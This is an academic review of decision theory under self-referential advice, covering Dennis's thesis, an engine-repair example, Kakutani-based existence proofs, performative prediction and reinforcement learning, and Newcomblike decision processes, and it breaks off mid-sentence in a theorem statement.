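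If the agent can randomise, its prior must include opponents who randomise with the same odds. Suppose the agent is certain that its opponent either always cooperates or always defects. When the agent considers tossing a coin, no world in its prior fits the claim that the opponent does the same, so the agent-referential formula divides by zero.

Dennis describes a situation to suit each reading. In the first, the opponent is an exact copy of the agent that runs the same program. If the program had led the agent to choose differently, the copy would have chosen differently too, so the agent-referential reading is natural. In the second, the "opponent" is a strategy that someone wrote on a chalkboard long ago after flipping a coin, and that happens to match the agent's. This suits the strategy-referential reading, because the strategy on the chalkboard would stay the same even if the agent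 changed its mind.

The agent-referential reading corresponds to evidential decision theory, and the strategy-referential reading to causal decision theory. The two theories also disagree about Newcomb's problem. Philosophers usually find that they conflict only when the agent faces a predictor or a copy of itself, or is linked to its surroundings in some other unusual way. Dennis argues that self-referential claims make the theories conflict over everyday advice too.

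### How a claim connects policy and world

Nothing links the repair a driver has in mind to the fault in the engine. The driver didn't cause the fault, and no hidden factor produced both the plan and the fault. So it may seem that the driver's plan can't be evidence about the engine.

But two independent causes can become correlated once somebody learns about a shared effect. Suppose a lamp lights only when two separate coin tosses match. Knowing one toss doesn't help anyone predict the other, but someone who sees the lamp lit and one coin showing heads knows that the other coin shows heads too. Researchers who study causal diagrams call a variable like the lamp a "collider" because arrows from two or more causes meet there.

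An agent's result is a collider, since both the policy and the world affect it. In "guess the bit", suppose the agent considers only the two deterministic policies and thinks the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever it guesses. If the agent accepts that it will guess wrong, only two of the four combinations of guess and bit remain, and in both the bit is the opposite of the guess. The agent can then infer the bit from its own policy, although neither affects the other.

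Dennis adds a third policy, tossing a fair coin, and changes the claim to "the world is one of the worst for your policy". On the agent-referential reading, each policy is worth what it was worth against the hostile predictor, so the agent tosses the coin. Both values of the bit then keep their probability of one half. (Some equations in the thesis give one third here, which is a misprint.)

On the strategy-referential reading, the world is correlated with the policy the agent ends up with. An agent that was going to guess 0 would conclude that the bit is 1, and would still believe this while considering a guess of 1, so it would want to switch. An agent that was going to guess 1 would likewise want to switch to 0. Only an agent that was going to toss a coin would have no reason to switch.

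### The engine, worked through

The driver whose car has broken down can try one repair or pay a mechanic. A working engine is worth 25 to the driver, and the mechanic always succeeds and charges 5, so hiring the mechanic is worth 20. (The thesis subtracts 2 at one point, which is another misprint.) A successful repair is worth 25 and a failed one 0, so the driver should attempt a repair only if its chance of success is above 20/25, or 80 per cent.

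Exactly one of six things is wrong, and each has a repair that always works on it. The driver gives these probabilities:

| Fault | Prior probability |
|---|---|
| Water in the fuel | 0.9 |
| Blocked air intake | 0.09 |
| Hole in the cylinder | 0.009 |
| Worn piston rings | 0.0009 |
| Bad spark plug | 0.00005 |
| Bad timing | 0.00005 |

Draining the fuel has an expected payoff of 0.9 × 25 = 22.5, so the driver tries it. The fault is actually in the timing, so the driver gets 0.

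Now a friend says that the driver's chance of fixing the engine is at most 50 per cent. Suppose that the driver takes this as a remark about the plan to drain the fuel. The driver rules out water in the fuel, which leaves a total probability of 0.1, and divides the other probabilities by 0.1. The blocked air intake rises from 0.09 to 0.9. The driver is now as confident about the air intake as before about the fuel, and sets out to clear it. If the friend repeats the remark after each change of plan, this happens:

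| Remarks so far | Likeliest fault | Its probability | Expected payoff of the best repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Water in the fuel | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| 1 | Blocked air intake | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| 2 | Hole in the cylinder | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| 3 | Worn piston rings | 0.9 | 22.5 |
| 4 | Spark plug or timing | 0.5 each | 12.5 |

The driver hires the mechanic only after the fourth remark. There is time for only one repair, so a driver who acted after any of the first three remarks would have failed.

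On the agent-referential reading, one claim is enough. It rules out water in the fuel when the driver considers draining the fuel, a blocked intake when the driver considers clearing the air intake, and so on for each repair. Every repair therefore has an expected payoff of 0. The claim does not affect the value of hiring the mechanic, which is still 20, so the driver hires the mechanic.

This result depends on the driver choosing a deterministic policy. Suppose the driver tosses a coin to decide between draining the fuel and hiring the mechanic. Even if there is water in the fuel, this policy has only a 50 per cent chance of leading the driver to fix the engine. The policy satisfies the claim in every world, so the driver keeps the original prior and expects ½ × 22.5 + ½ × 20 = 21.25. That is more than the 20 from hiring the mechanic, and no other policy has a higher expected payoff. But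 because the real fault is the timing, the policy earns 10 on average.

The friend can close this loophole by saying instead that any repair the driver attempts has at most a 50 per cent chance of working. Each attempt is then worth at most 12.5, so a driver who may randomise still hires the mechanic outright.

The strategy-referential reading gives no answer with this prior. A driver who planned to hire the mechanic would satisfy the claim whatever the fault, learn nothing from it, and prefer to drain the fuel. A driver who planned to drain the fuel would rule out water and switch to the air intake. A driver who planned any other repair would rule out only the fault it fixes and prefer to drain the fuel. Randomising doesn't help, because the claim excludes a fault only if the driver chooses the matching repair with probability above one half. At most one repair can meet that condition, and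 the driver then prefers another.

The claim would hold under some beliefs. For example, a driver who gave even odds to the spark plug and the timing would hire the mechanic. The repeated remarks lead to this belief because the driver still excludes everything the earlier remarks ruled out. The strategy-referential formula never produces it because the formula starts again from the prior and applies the claim to a single policy.

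Both formulas also handle encouragement badly. Suppose the friend says, "Whatever repair you attempt will work." A sensible listener would take this as support for the original plan. On the agent-referential reading, however, each repair is certain to succeed when the driver considers it, so all six are worth 25. The driver has no reason to prefer draining the fuel, which seemed 90 per cent likely to work, to changing the spark plug, which had one chance in 20,000. This happens because the rescaling step discards how improbable the claim was under each policy. The strategy-referential reading also gives no reason to prefer one repair, because all six are fixed points.

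### Whether a better prior would do the same work

A Bayesian can reply that the driver's only problem is a bad prior. If the driver had thought the six faults equally likely, each repair would have been worth 25/6, or about 4.17, and the driver would have hired the mechanic without any advice. More generally, under the strategy-referential reading, if the original beliefs don't vary with the policy, neither do the updated ones, so a designer who knew the updated beliefs could have supplied them as the prior.

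Dennis's answer concerns the designer's effort. He measures a problem description by its specification error, which is the best value attainable in the true world minus the value of the policy the agent computes from the description. The best value here is 25, from repairing the timing. The error is 25 with the driver's original prior and falls to 5 with the friend's claim. The designer could reduce it to 0 by naming the true fault, but would first have to find that fault.

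The uniform prior also has an error of 5, but writing it requires a list of possible faults, which telling the agent "You will be unable to fix it" does not. With six faults, the prior takes one line to write. For a real engine, the designer would have to list everything that can go wrong, and for the stock market it is hard to see what the list would contain.

Dennis's chess example makes the same point about effort. A Bayesian might suggest "the opponent plays perfectly", which is just as short as "the opponent is the worst one for you". But a best response to one perfect player only has to handle the moves that player makes. It can blunder after any other move and still be a best response, whereas the worst-case requirement rules out such blunders.

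In some problems, the agent-referential reading leads to choices that would not be best under any fixed prior. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's expected payoff, 1 − p + 2q, falls as p rises for every value of q, so no fixed belief about the opponent makes cooperation the best choice.

Dennis concludes that a Bayesian designer will sometimes do best to build an agent that isn't Bayesian. He supports this with examples, but doesn't prove that every adequate prior for chess or the stock market would have to be long. In the engine example, a simple prior leads to the same choice, so the example shows only that a claim can save the designer work.

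### Which reading is correct

Dennis draws a causal diagram for each version of the prisoner's dilemma. In the copy version, arrows run from the shared program to both players' moves. In the chalkboard version, there is no shared cause. The diagrams suggest a possible rule for choosing which reading to use, that the agent-referential reading applies wherever a common cause links the agent's policy to the world.

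Dennis warns against that rule. He cites "Banana", an example from Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*. Dennis says it has the same causal model as the twin prisoner's dilemma but doesn't call for the agent-referential reading. If he is right, the diagram alone can't determine the reading. He leaves the question to future work and assumes that his agents reason as evidential decision theorists within whatever model he gives them.

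In a discussion of Newcomb's problem, Glymour and Meek argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* that much of the dispute between causal and evidential theorists depends on the distinction between learning that an event occurs and learning that someone acts to bring it about. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains that, on this view, both camps can use the same formula for expected value but disagree about whether the agent's act is an intervention, meaning that it is independent of its usual causes. The diagram doesn't show whether the agent's choice is an intervention. If it is, it breaks the link to the shared program and the copy's move stays the same; otherwise, the link remains.

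The engine has no such link to break, and the dispute is about the order of two steps. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, discusses agents who receive reliable news about the results of their own choices. One such agent and his sister each have a gift under the tree, and one gift contains a toy while the other contains a lump of coal. He will put a sticker on one of the gifts, which doesn't change what is inside, and an oracle tells him that the gift with the sticker will contain the toy. The causal structure matches the engine's, because the oracle's news is about a joint effect of the sticker and the earlier packing of the gifts.

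Gallow explains that in Hitchcock's theory, the agent first supposes an act and then takes the news into account. If the sticker goes on his own gift, the toy must be there, so that choice is worth 1 (counting the toy as 1 and the coal as 0) and the other is worth 0. In a case like this, Hitchcock's theory matches the agent-referential update. In orthodox causal decision theory, the agent takes in the news first, which leaves the toy equally likely to be in either gift. He then compares the acts with the contents held fixed, so both choices are worth one half.

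Gallow sides with the orthodox theory. He thinks putting the sticker on one's own gift is appealing because people confuse control over what they have reason to believe with control over what is true. He imagines that the sister makes the choice, values the toy at $100, and must pay $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. Someone who could see inside the gifts would think she was wasting the $90, whichever gift held the toy.

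The same test gives a mixed result for the engine. Someone who knew that the timing was at fault would see that the agent-referential driver is wrong to believe a timing repair would fail. That claim can't be true of all six repairs, because every fault has a repair that works. But this observer would not object to the driver's decision. The driver couldn't have known that the timing was at fault, and the mechanic's 20 is better than the 0 from draining the fuel. The driver's fee also buys a working engine, while the sister's $90 buys nothing.

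A causal decision theorist can reject the agent-referential account of what would have happened and still accept the advice it leads to. Dennis proves that such agreement is common, with the twin prisoner's dilemma among the exceptions.

### When the claim is false

The update formulas treat a claim as certain, so they do not protect against a mistaken or dishonest adviser. Suppose there is water in the fuel. Without advice, the driver would drain it and earn 25, but a driver who accepts the friend's claim hires the mechanic and earns 20. The driver may also not notice the mistake, because a driver who hires the mechanic never fixes the engine personally, just as the friend predicted.

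A more cautious agent could treat the claim as testimony. In the agent-referential formula, it would replace F(π, w) with the probability that the adviser would make the claim if π and w were the actual pair. Say that the friend gives the warning with probability r if the repair under consideration would fail, and with probability 1 − r if it would work. The driver's probability that draining the fuel will work is then

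0.9(1 − r) / (0.9(1 − r) + 0.1r).

This drops below the 80 per cent threshold once r exceeds 9/13, or about 0.69. The friend doesn't have to be very reliable, partly because a driver who wrongly heeds the warning loses only 5, while one who wrongly ignores it loses 20.

Treating the claim as testimony also lets the driver recover from bad advice. With r = 0.9, the driver's probability that draining the fuel will work falls to one half, and the driver plans to hire the mechanic. Suppose the driver then notices drops of water near the fuel cap, which are 20 times as likely if there is water in the fuel as if there is not. The probability rises to 20/21, draining the fuel is worth about 23.8, and the driver goes back to the original plan, which works. Dennis's formula would have set the probability to zero, and no evidence could then have raised it.

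## When a policy consistent with the claim exists

On the strategy-referential reading, an agent that is told how well its policy will do has to find a policy and a belief that are consistent with each other, and such a pair doesn't always exist. Economists faced the same problem with published forecasts, which can change the events they describe. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, traces the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts are generally impossible because publishing a forecast can make it wrong. For example, a forecast of high turnout might persuade people that their votes won't matter, which would lower turnout.

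In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon identified a condition under which a public forecast can still come true. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) retells Simon's version of the argument. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and a graph shows the outcome each forecast would produce. At a forecast of 0, the outcome is at least 0, so the graph starts on or above the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. At a forecast of 1, the outcome is at most 1, so the graph ends on or below the diagonal. If outcomes respond continuously, the graph has no gaps, so it must meet the diagonal at some point, and the forecast at that point comes true.

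This argument doesn't cover an agent's choice of policy, because an agent's best response can change abruptly. In "guess the bit", an agent that thinks 0 is slightly more likely than 1 should always guess 0, but a small change in its beliefs can make it switch to always guessing 1. Dennis therefore uses a more general fixed-point theorem.

### The theorem and its proof

For a claim F, which is a set of policy-world pairs, let F_π be the set of worlds that fit the policy π. Dennis places two conditions on the claim:

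- Unilateral consistency: every policy has at least one world that fits it.
- Closedness: if a sequence of pairs in F approaches a limit, the limit is also in F.

By Theorem 4 of the thesis, if a problem has finitely many actions and parameter values, then for any claim that meets both conditions there are a policy π* and a belief such that, under the belief, the world certainly fits π* and π* is a best response. An optimal agent can then hold this belief and act on it without contradicting the claim.

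The proof relies on a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. The theorem concerns a set S in ordinary finite-dimensional space that is convex (it contains every weighted average of its points) and compact (it is bounded and includes its boundary). Suppose a rule assigns to each point x of S a non-empty convex subset φ(x) of S, and the set of all pairs (x, y) with y in φ(x) is closed. Then some point x lies in its own set φ(x).

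Dennis applies this theorem to pairs of beliefs and policies, and treats a belief over worlds as a point in finite-dimensional space. That is a mistake, because there are infinitely many worlds even in "guess the bit", one for each probability that the bit is 0. A version of Kakutani's theorem for infinite-dimensional spaces exists, but there is also an elementary repair. Suppose an agent gives each world w the probability b(w). Its average world m gives each parameter value θ the probability

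m(θ) = Σ b(w) · w(θ), summed over the worlds the agent considers possible.

Expected value depends only on this average, because Σ b(w) · U(π, w) = U(π, m). For example, the agent that is certain a coin is fair and the one that suspects it has two heads or two tails share the same average world. The average world is a distribution over finitely many parameter values, so it has finitely many coordinates.

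Let C(π) be the set of all averages of worlds in F_π, and let BR(m) be the set of best responses to m. The rule assigns to each pair (m, π) all the pairs (m′, π′) in which m′ is in C(π) and π′ is in BR(m). It meets Kakutani's conditions for these reasons:

1. The sets are non-empty. Unilateral consistency provides a world for C(π), and with finitely many actions there is always a best one.
2. The sets are convex. C(π) contains all averages by definition. If two policies are both best responses to m, they earn the same in m, and so does any mixture of them.
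3. The rule is closed. If a policy is a best response to each average world in a sequence, and both the policies and the average worlds approach limits, the limiting policy is a best response to the limiting average world, because expected value changes continuously. The argument for C(π) uses a fact from geometry: with k parameter values, every point of C(π) is an average of at most k worlds from F_π. When a sequence of such averages approaches a limit, some subsequence has worlds and weights that approach limits too. Closedness of F ensures that the limiting worlds fit the limiting policy.

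Kakutani's theorem then gives a pair (m*, π*) with m* in C(π*) and π* in BR(m*). Since m* is a weighted average of finitely many worlds that fit π*, an agent can use those weights as its probabilities for the worlds. Such an agent is certain of the claim and has no better policy than π*.

Randomised policies matter because they make the set of policies convex. With two actions, the randomised policies form the interval from 0 to 1, and the deterministic policies are its two endpoints. When the two actions are equally good, the best responses fill the interval, so the rule can pass from one action to the other without a gap.

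Dennis models the proof on John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium, and says that Nash's theorem follows from his own. With two players, this is easy to see, because the claim is "your opponent plays a best response to your strategy" and a fixed point is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other. With more players, deriving Nash's theorem needs further argument, because averaging several ways the opponents might play can make their moves correlated.

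### How each condition can fail

The claim "you choose action 1" restricts the policy but not the world. No world makes the claim true under any other policy, so the claim isn't unilaterally consistent. In the prisoner's dilemma, no optimal agent can believe "you will cooperate" on the strategy-referential reading, because defecting earns 1 more whatever the opponent does. But in "guess the bit", an agent can consistently believe "you will guess 0" if it thinks the bit is 0. So unilateral consistency, though sufficient for the theorem, isn't necessary for every claim. Dennis doesn't try to reason about claims that exclude policies outright, though some worst-case planning methods do.

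Closedness is harder to see, and Dennis illustrates it with the claim "the world is one of the worst for your policy" in "guess the bit". Under this claim, the bit must be whichever value the agent guesses less often. If the agent guesses 0 with probability one half, every world is equally bad, so all of them fit the claim. As before, the only fixed point is a fair coin toss, with even odds on the bit.

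The fixed point still exists if the claim adds that the bit is settled and not random. At one half, the bit is then certainly 0 or certainly 1, but the agent can be unsure which, so its average world can still give even odds.

The consistent policy disappears if the claim also sets the bit to 0 when the agent guesses 0 exactly half the time. An agent that guesses 0 at most half the time then knows that the bit is 0 and prefers to guess 0. An agent that guesses 0 more than half the time knows that the bit is 1 and prefers to guess 1. Each policy therefore leads to a belief under which another policy is better. The claim isn't closed, because policies that guess 0 slightly more than half the time pair with a bit of 1, but their limit, a fair coin toss, pairs only with a bit of 0.

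Dennis calls this claim unnatural, since it took deliberate work to construct. But a program that finds the worst bit for a policy has to pick one when the bits tie. More generally, if a predictor assigns exactly one world to each policy, closedness is equivalent to continuity. A program that always outputs a definite bit, but not always the same one, must jump somewhere as the policy varies, so it can't satisfy the condition.

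A jump doesn't always remove the fixed point. One predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box whenever the player's probability of one-boxing is above one half. If the prediction varies with the policy under consideration, the player has no optimal policy. If the prediction is held fixed, two-boxing is always better by 1,000. Two-boxing is then a fixed point, because the predictor leaves the box empty for a player who two-boxes, and two-boxing is the best response to an empty box.

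If the agent can use only deterministic policies, both conditions can hold even when there is no fixed point. Suppose the predictor always sets the bit to the opposite of the agent's guess. The claim then contains two pairs, one for each policy, and is closed because every finite set is closed. Yet whichever value the agent guesses, it has an incentive to switch to the other. Allowing randomised policies restores the fixed point only if the predictor responds to the agent's probabilities. If it responds to the sampled guess, the bit depends on the guess itself, and no single world w in U(π, w) can represent that dependence.

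### Environments that respond to a deployed policy

The same question of existence arises in research on performative prediction, which studies models whose deployment changes the data they predict. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (2024) calls a policy performatively stable if no other policy gets more reward in the environment that the first policy brings about. It calls a policy performatively optimal if no other policy gets more reward when each is evaluated in the environment it brings about itself.

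Stability closely matches the strategy-referential reading of the claim "the environment is the one your policy brings about", and optimality closely matches the agent-referential reading. *Performative Prediction* (2020) notes that stability and optimality coincide when the data don't depend on the model. Otherwise, they can differ greatly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable model is the same however strongly the data depend on the deployed model, and its loss can exceed the lowest possible loss by any amount.

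*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a stable solution exists when rewards and transition probabilities change by at most a fixed multiple of the change in the policy's occupancy measure. This measure records how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The proof again uses Kakutani's theorem, but applies it to occupancy measures instead of policies.

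This substitution helps with convexity. In a problem with many steps, two optimal policies can each include bad actions in states they never reach. A policy that mixes their actions state by state may reach those states and take the bad actions, so the set of policies that are optimal from the starting state need not be convex. But the set of optimal occupancy measures is convex, because total reward is a linear function of the occupancy measure.

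Smoothness is a strong assumption. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, points out that it is hard to verify and can fail when other agents respond to the policy, because their best responses often jump. Without it, no single policy may be stable. Mandal therefore considers mixtures of policies. The agent draws a policy at the start of each episode and follows it throughout, and the environment responds to the policy drawn. The stability gap of a mixture μ is

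max over π′ of E[V(π′, M(π))] − E[V(π, M(π))],

where π is drawn from μ, M(π) is the environment that π brings about, and V is the value of a policy in an environment. The gap measures how much the agent would gain by using one policy π′ throughout if the environments stayed the same.

In "guess the bit" with ties going to 0, mixing policies nearly makes up for the lack of a fixed point. For example, an agent might draw one of two policies with equal probability. The first guesses 0 with probability 0.5, so the bit is 0. The second guesses 0 with probability 0.51, so the bit is 1. The agent earns 0.5 under the first and 0.49 under the second, for an average of 0.495. Since the bit is 0 half the time, any fixed policy would earn 0.5, which is 0.005 more. Moving the second policy's probability closer to 0.5 makes this gap arbitrarily small but never zero.

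Mandal builds on work by Farina and Perdomo, who showed that mixtures can approach stability in performative prediction no matter how the data respond. Mandal proves that this doesn't carry over to reinforcement learning when the policy also affects the transitions between states. In one such environment, every mixture has a gap above some fixed positive amount. A weaker property, local stability, is always attainable in the limit. It weights possible improvements by how often the deployed policy visits each state, so it can miss gains that require several changes at once. Suppose an agent earns a reward only if it opens a door and then presses a button. A policy that does neither never reaches the button, and opening the door alone gains nothing. The policy is therefore locally stable, although doing both would be better.

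Mandal recovers approximate stability in the stronger sense by limiting how much the transition probabilities can vary between policies, while still allowing them to jump. The remaining gap is at most proportional to the variation allowed. If the agent learns only from the episodes it plays, no algorithm can, in general, eliminate the gap.

### Fixed points that do not help

Even when Theorem 4 guarantees a fixed point, the agent may not choose it. In "guess the bit", the worst-case claim is consistent only with tossing a fair coin, but an agent that gives the bit even odds has no reason to toss one, because always guessing 0 also earns one half. Dennis describes a "stubborn" agent that guesses 0 whenever the odds are even. It is as optimal as any other agent, but no belief that satisfies the claim can produce its behaviour. If it gives a bit of 0 at least even odds, it guesses 0, and under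 the claim the bit is then 1. If it thinks a 1 is more likely, it guesses 1, and the bit is then 0. A designer can prevent this by making the agent choose the policy that fits the claim whenever several policies tie.

Some claims have several fixed points, or come true only because the agent believes them. Dennis describes an agent that can either invest or stay safe. Investing earns 2 in a good market and 0 in a bad one, while staying safe earns 1. The agent gives equal probability to three worlds: the market is certainly good, certainly bad, or good with probability one half. Its average probability of a good market is one half, so both actions have an expected payoff of 1.

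Let g be the probability of a good market and r the probability that the agent invests. An optimistic adviser tells the agent that "the market is good or you invest" is more likely than "the market is bad or you stay safe". The first has probability 1 − (1 − g)(1 − r) and the second 1 − gr, so the adviser's claim is true exactly when g + r is above 1. A pessimistic adviser says that g + r is below 1.

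An agent that believes the optimist and plans to invest (r = 1) can rule out the certainly bad market. Its average probability of a good market rises to 0.75, so investing is the best action. An agent that believes the pessimist and plans to stay safe (r = 0) can rule out the certainly good market. Its average probability of a good market falls to 0.25, so staying safe is best. If the market is actually good with probability one half, g + r is 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The advisers contradict each other, but whichever one the agent believes is right. The agent's expected earnings in that market are 1 either way, so a perfect record of predictions doesn't show whether the advice was useful.

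Neither adviser's claim satisfies the conditions of Theorem 4. The claims aren't closed, because their inequalities are strict, and the optimist's claim allows no world if the agent is certain to stay safe, since g can't be above 1. Allowing equality would fix both problems, but an agent that planned to invest could no longer rule out a market that is certain to be bad.

A change to "guess the bit" gives a clearer case of several fixed points. A correct guess of 0 now earns 2 and a correct guess of 1 earns 1, and the agent learns that the world is the best one for its policy. On the strategy-referential reading, it can believe that the bit is 0 and guess 0, or believe that the bit is 1 and guess 1. Both are consistent, although the second earns half as much. On the agent-referential reading, it compares the two results and guesses 0. (Dennis lists a third fixed point with a fair coin and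 even odds, but guessing 0 is better at even odds. In the correct one, the agent guesses 0 with probability one third and thinks the bit is 0 with probability one third.)

Published forecasts can have poor fixed points too. Perdomo proves that a forecaster who may randomise can efficiently find forecasts that match outcomes on average, including within many chosen groups of cases, even if a small change in the forecast can make outcomes jump. But such forecasts can have the largest possible error. Suppose an event always happens with the probability the forecaster announces. A forecast of one half is correct as a probability, but its expected squared error is one quarter, the highest of any forecast here. A forecast of 0 or 1 would have no error.

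A forecaster who selects the fixed point with the best score is also choosing what will happen. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) discusses procedures that repeatedly improve the forecast, holding the outcome probabilities fixed at each step. The fixed point they reach depends on factors such as the starting forecast. The paper suggests that an AI model trained this way could be safer, because it wouldn't select among fixed points to serve a goal. But such a procedure can also settle on a poor fixed point.

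A fixed point can also require a belief that the agent's prior never leads to. Dennis adds an option to abstain from guessing, worth 0.1. The example fails with that payoff because guessing at even odds already earns 0.5, but it works with a payoff of 0.6. Suppose the agent gives 99 per cent probability to a world where the bit is certainly 0 and 1 per cent to a world where the bit is random with even odds, so its overall probability that the bit is 0 is 0.995. It is then told, "If you guess, your chance of being right is at most 50 per cent."

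| Agent plans to | World ruled out | Probability that the bit is 0 | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess 0 | The bit is certainly 0 | 0.5 | Abstain |
| Abstain | None | 0.995 | Guess 0 |
| Guess 1 | None | 0.995 | Guess 0 |

Randomising between these options doesn't help. If the agent might guess and would favour 0, it rules out the first world and prefers to abstain. Otherwise it keeps its prior and prefers to guess 0. Yet the claim meets both conditions of Theorem 4 and has a fixed point, in which the agent is certain that the bit is random and abstains. The strategy-referential update can't produce that belief, because an agent that abstains learns nothing from a warning about guesses. Similarly, the driver with the broken engine learned nothing about the fault from planning to hire the mechanic.

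Without the words "if you guess", an agent that thought the bit was 0 with probability 0.6 could split its choices equally between guessing 0 and abstaining. Both options would earn 0.6, and its overall chance of guessing correctly would stay below 50 per cent.

### When the two readings agree

Dennis's preference for the simpler agent-referential reading depends on knowing when both readings lead to the same behaviour. Theorem 5 gives a condition for that. Let m_π be the agent's average world on the supposition that it adopts π. Dennis says that a claim allows "assisting suboptimal strategies" if, for some belief that fits the claim, there are policies π and π′ that satisfy three inequalities:

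- U(π, m_π) < U(π′, m_π)
- U(π, m_π′) < U(π′, m_π′)
- U(π, m_π) > U(π′, m_π′)

Here π′ is better than π in both worlds, but π earns more in its own world than π′ earns in its own, because the world linked to π is better for both policies.

The twin prisoner's dilemma satisfies all three inequalities, with cooperation as π and defection as π′. Defecting earns more whether the opponent cooperates or defects, but an agent whose twin makes the same choice earns more by cooperating. Newcomb's problem has the same structure, with one-boxing as π.

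Theorem 5 says that if a closed, unilaterally consistent claim never does this, the policy an agent chooses on the agent-referential reading is also consistent with the strategy-referential one. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Let π be the agent's choice, and suppose that it isn't a best response to any average world in C(π). For each of those worlds, some policy does better.
2. A single policy π′ then does better than π in all of them, by at least some fixed amount c. Dennis asserts this without an argument, but it follows from the minimax theorem, because C(π) is convex and compact and payoffs are linear in both the policy and the average world.
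3. Let π_ε follow π′ with a small probability ε and π otherwise. It beats π by at least εc in every average world in C(π), including m_π.
4. Since the agent chose π, π_ε doesn't earn more in its own world than π earns in m_π. If π_ε also beat π in its own world, the claim would be assisting π. So π does at least as well as π_ε there, and therefore at least as well as π′.
5. As ε shrinks to zero, some sequence of these worlds approaches a limit, which lies in C(π) because the claim is closed. In the limit, π still does at least as well as π′, which contradicts step 2.

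Step 4 has a gap. The third inequality requires π_ε to earn less than π, but if π_ε doesn't earn more, it may earn the same. A variant of the twin prisoner's dilemma shows that the theorem itself fails when policies tie. Suppose the opponent cooperates with half the agent's probability. If the agent cooperates with probability p, it earns 1 − p + 2(p/2) = 1, whatever p is. The third inequality never holds, so the claim passes Dennis's test. Yet the agent may cooperate on the agent-referential reading, because every policy ties, while it must defect on the strategy-referential reading. Replacing ">" with "≥" in the third inequality rules out this case and makes step 4 valid.

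The theorem also assumes that the agent-referential reading has a best policy, which isn't guaranteed even for a closed claim. Suppose the Newcomb predictor with a threshold may either fill the box or leave it empty when the player's probability of one-boxing is exactly one half, and the player gives the two possibilities even odds. The claim is now closed, but the player's expected payoff still only approaches 1,000,500 as the probability of one-boxing falls toward one half, and no policy reaches it.

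Dennis relies on Theorem 5 to justify using the simpler reading for the engine, where the claim was that the driver's chance of fixing it is at most 50 per cent. If the driver may randomise, this claim fails the test. Tossing a coin between draining the fuel and changing the spark plug satisfies the claim whatever the fault, so the driver keeps the original prior and expects about 11.25. If the driver instead drains the fuel with probability 0.6 and otherwise hires the mechanic, the claim holds only if the fault is not water. The driver must therefore rule out water, which leaves an expected payoff of 0.4 × 20 = 8. But the second policy is better under either belief. Its expected payoff is 21.5 rather than 11.25 under the prior, and 8 rather than almost nothing once the driver rules out water.

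However, Dennis assumes more than the proof requires, because the proof only compares the agent's chosen policy with others. It is enough that no alternative beats the chosen policy under both the belief that goes with the chosen policy and the belief that goes with the alternative. The driver's best policy on the agent-referential reading, which is to toss a coin to decide whether to drain the fuel or hire the mechanic, meets this weaker condition.

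That policy is consistent with the strategy-referential reading, but only if the driver holds a different belief. If the driver thought water in the fuel was 80 per cent likely, draining the fuel and hiring the mechanic would both be worth 20, and tossing a coin would be a best response. The driver actually thinks it is 90 per cent likely, which makes draining the fuel better. Theorem 5 guarantees that some belief supports the chosen policy, but the agent need not hold that belief or be able to reach it from its prior.

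## Learning by trial and error when the environment reads the policy

An agent that learns by trial and error tries actions, records the rewards and comes to prefer whichever actions have brought the best rewards. It has no stated beliefs for an adviser to correct. Whether it ends up with a policy and estimates that fit each other depends on how it learns. Bell and colleagues studied this for value-based learners.

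Their model, the Newcomblike decision process, extends the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. In a Markov decision process, the environment is in one of several states, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a Newcomblike decision process, these probabilities also depend on the agent's policy π. Both models use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so a reward k steps in the future is multiplied by γ^k.

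The odds are specified even for actions that π never takes, so two-boxing has a definite payoff even for an agent that always one-boxes. The environment can also respond to the policy in any way, whereas game theorists usually assume that the other players choose best responses. Bell and colleagues want this freedom because people don't reason like expected-utility maximisers about rare events such as car crashes, and because other drivers know only a simplified version of a self-driving car's policy.

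### What the learner estimates

A value-based learner keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a. This number estimates the total discounted reward that follows if the agent takes a in s. In Q-learning, the best-known method, an agent that takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′ makes this update:

The Q-learning update is Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)), where the maximum is over all actions a′.

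The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The agent also needs a rule for choosing actions. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it tries another. A softmax agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/β), where β is the temperature. At high temperatures it chooses almost evenly, and at low ones it nearly always takes the action with the highest estimate. Designers usually lower ε or β as learning proceeds.

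The table has an entry for every action but none for the policy. This does no harm in a Markov decision process, because an action's consequences don't depend on how likely the agent was to take it. In Newcomb's problem, the consequences do depend on that probability. If the predictor again fills the opaque box with probability p, the player's own probability of one-boxing, then one-boxing is worth 1,000,000p and two-boxing 1,000,000p + 1,000.

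| p | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 | 500,500 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000 |

The policy's value is still highest at p = 1. But in every row two-boxing is worth 1,000 more than one-boxing, and the learner compares the two actions within a row. Its table does not represent moves from one row to another.

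### Convergence only to ratifiable policies

Let q_π(a | s) be the true value of action a in state s for an agent whose policy is π. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in every state, each action it takes with positive probability has the highest q_π. This is the test of whether the agent could do better when the world assigned to its policy is held fixed. The term comes from philosophical decision theory, where some authors hold that a decision is rational only if the agent would still endorse the act after learning what it had decided. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the sampled action as the act.

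Their main theorem makes two assumptions about the learner:

- It is greedy in the limit. The probability that it takes an action whose estimate is at or very near the highest approaches 1.
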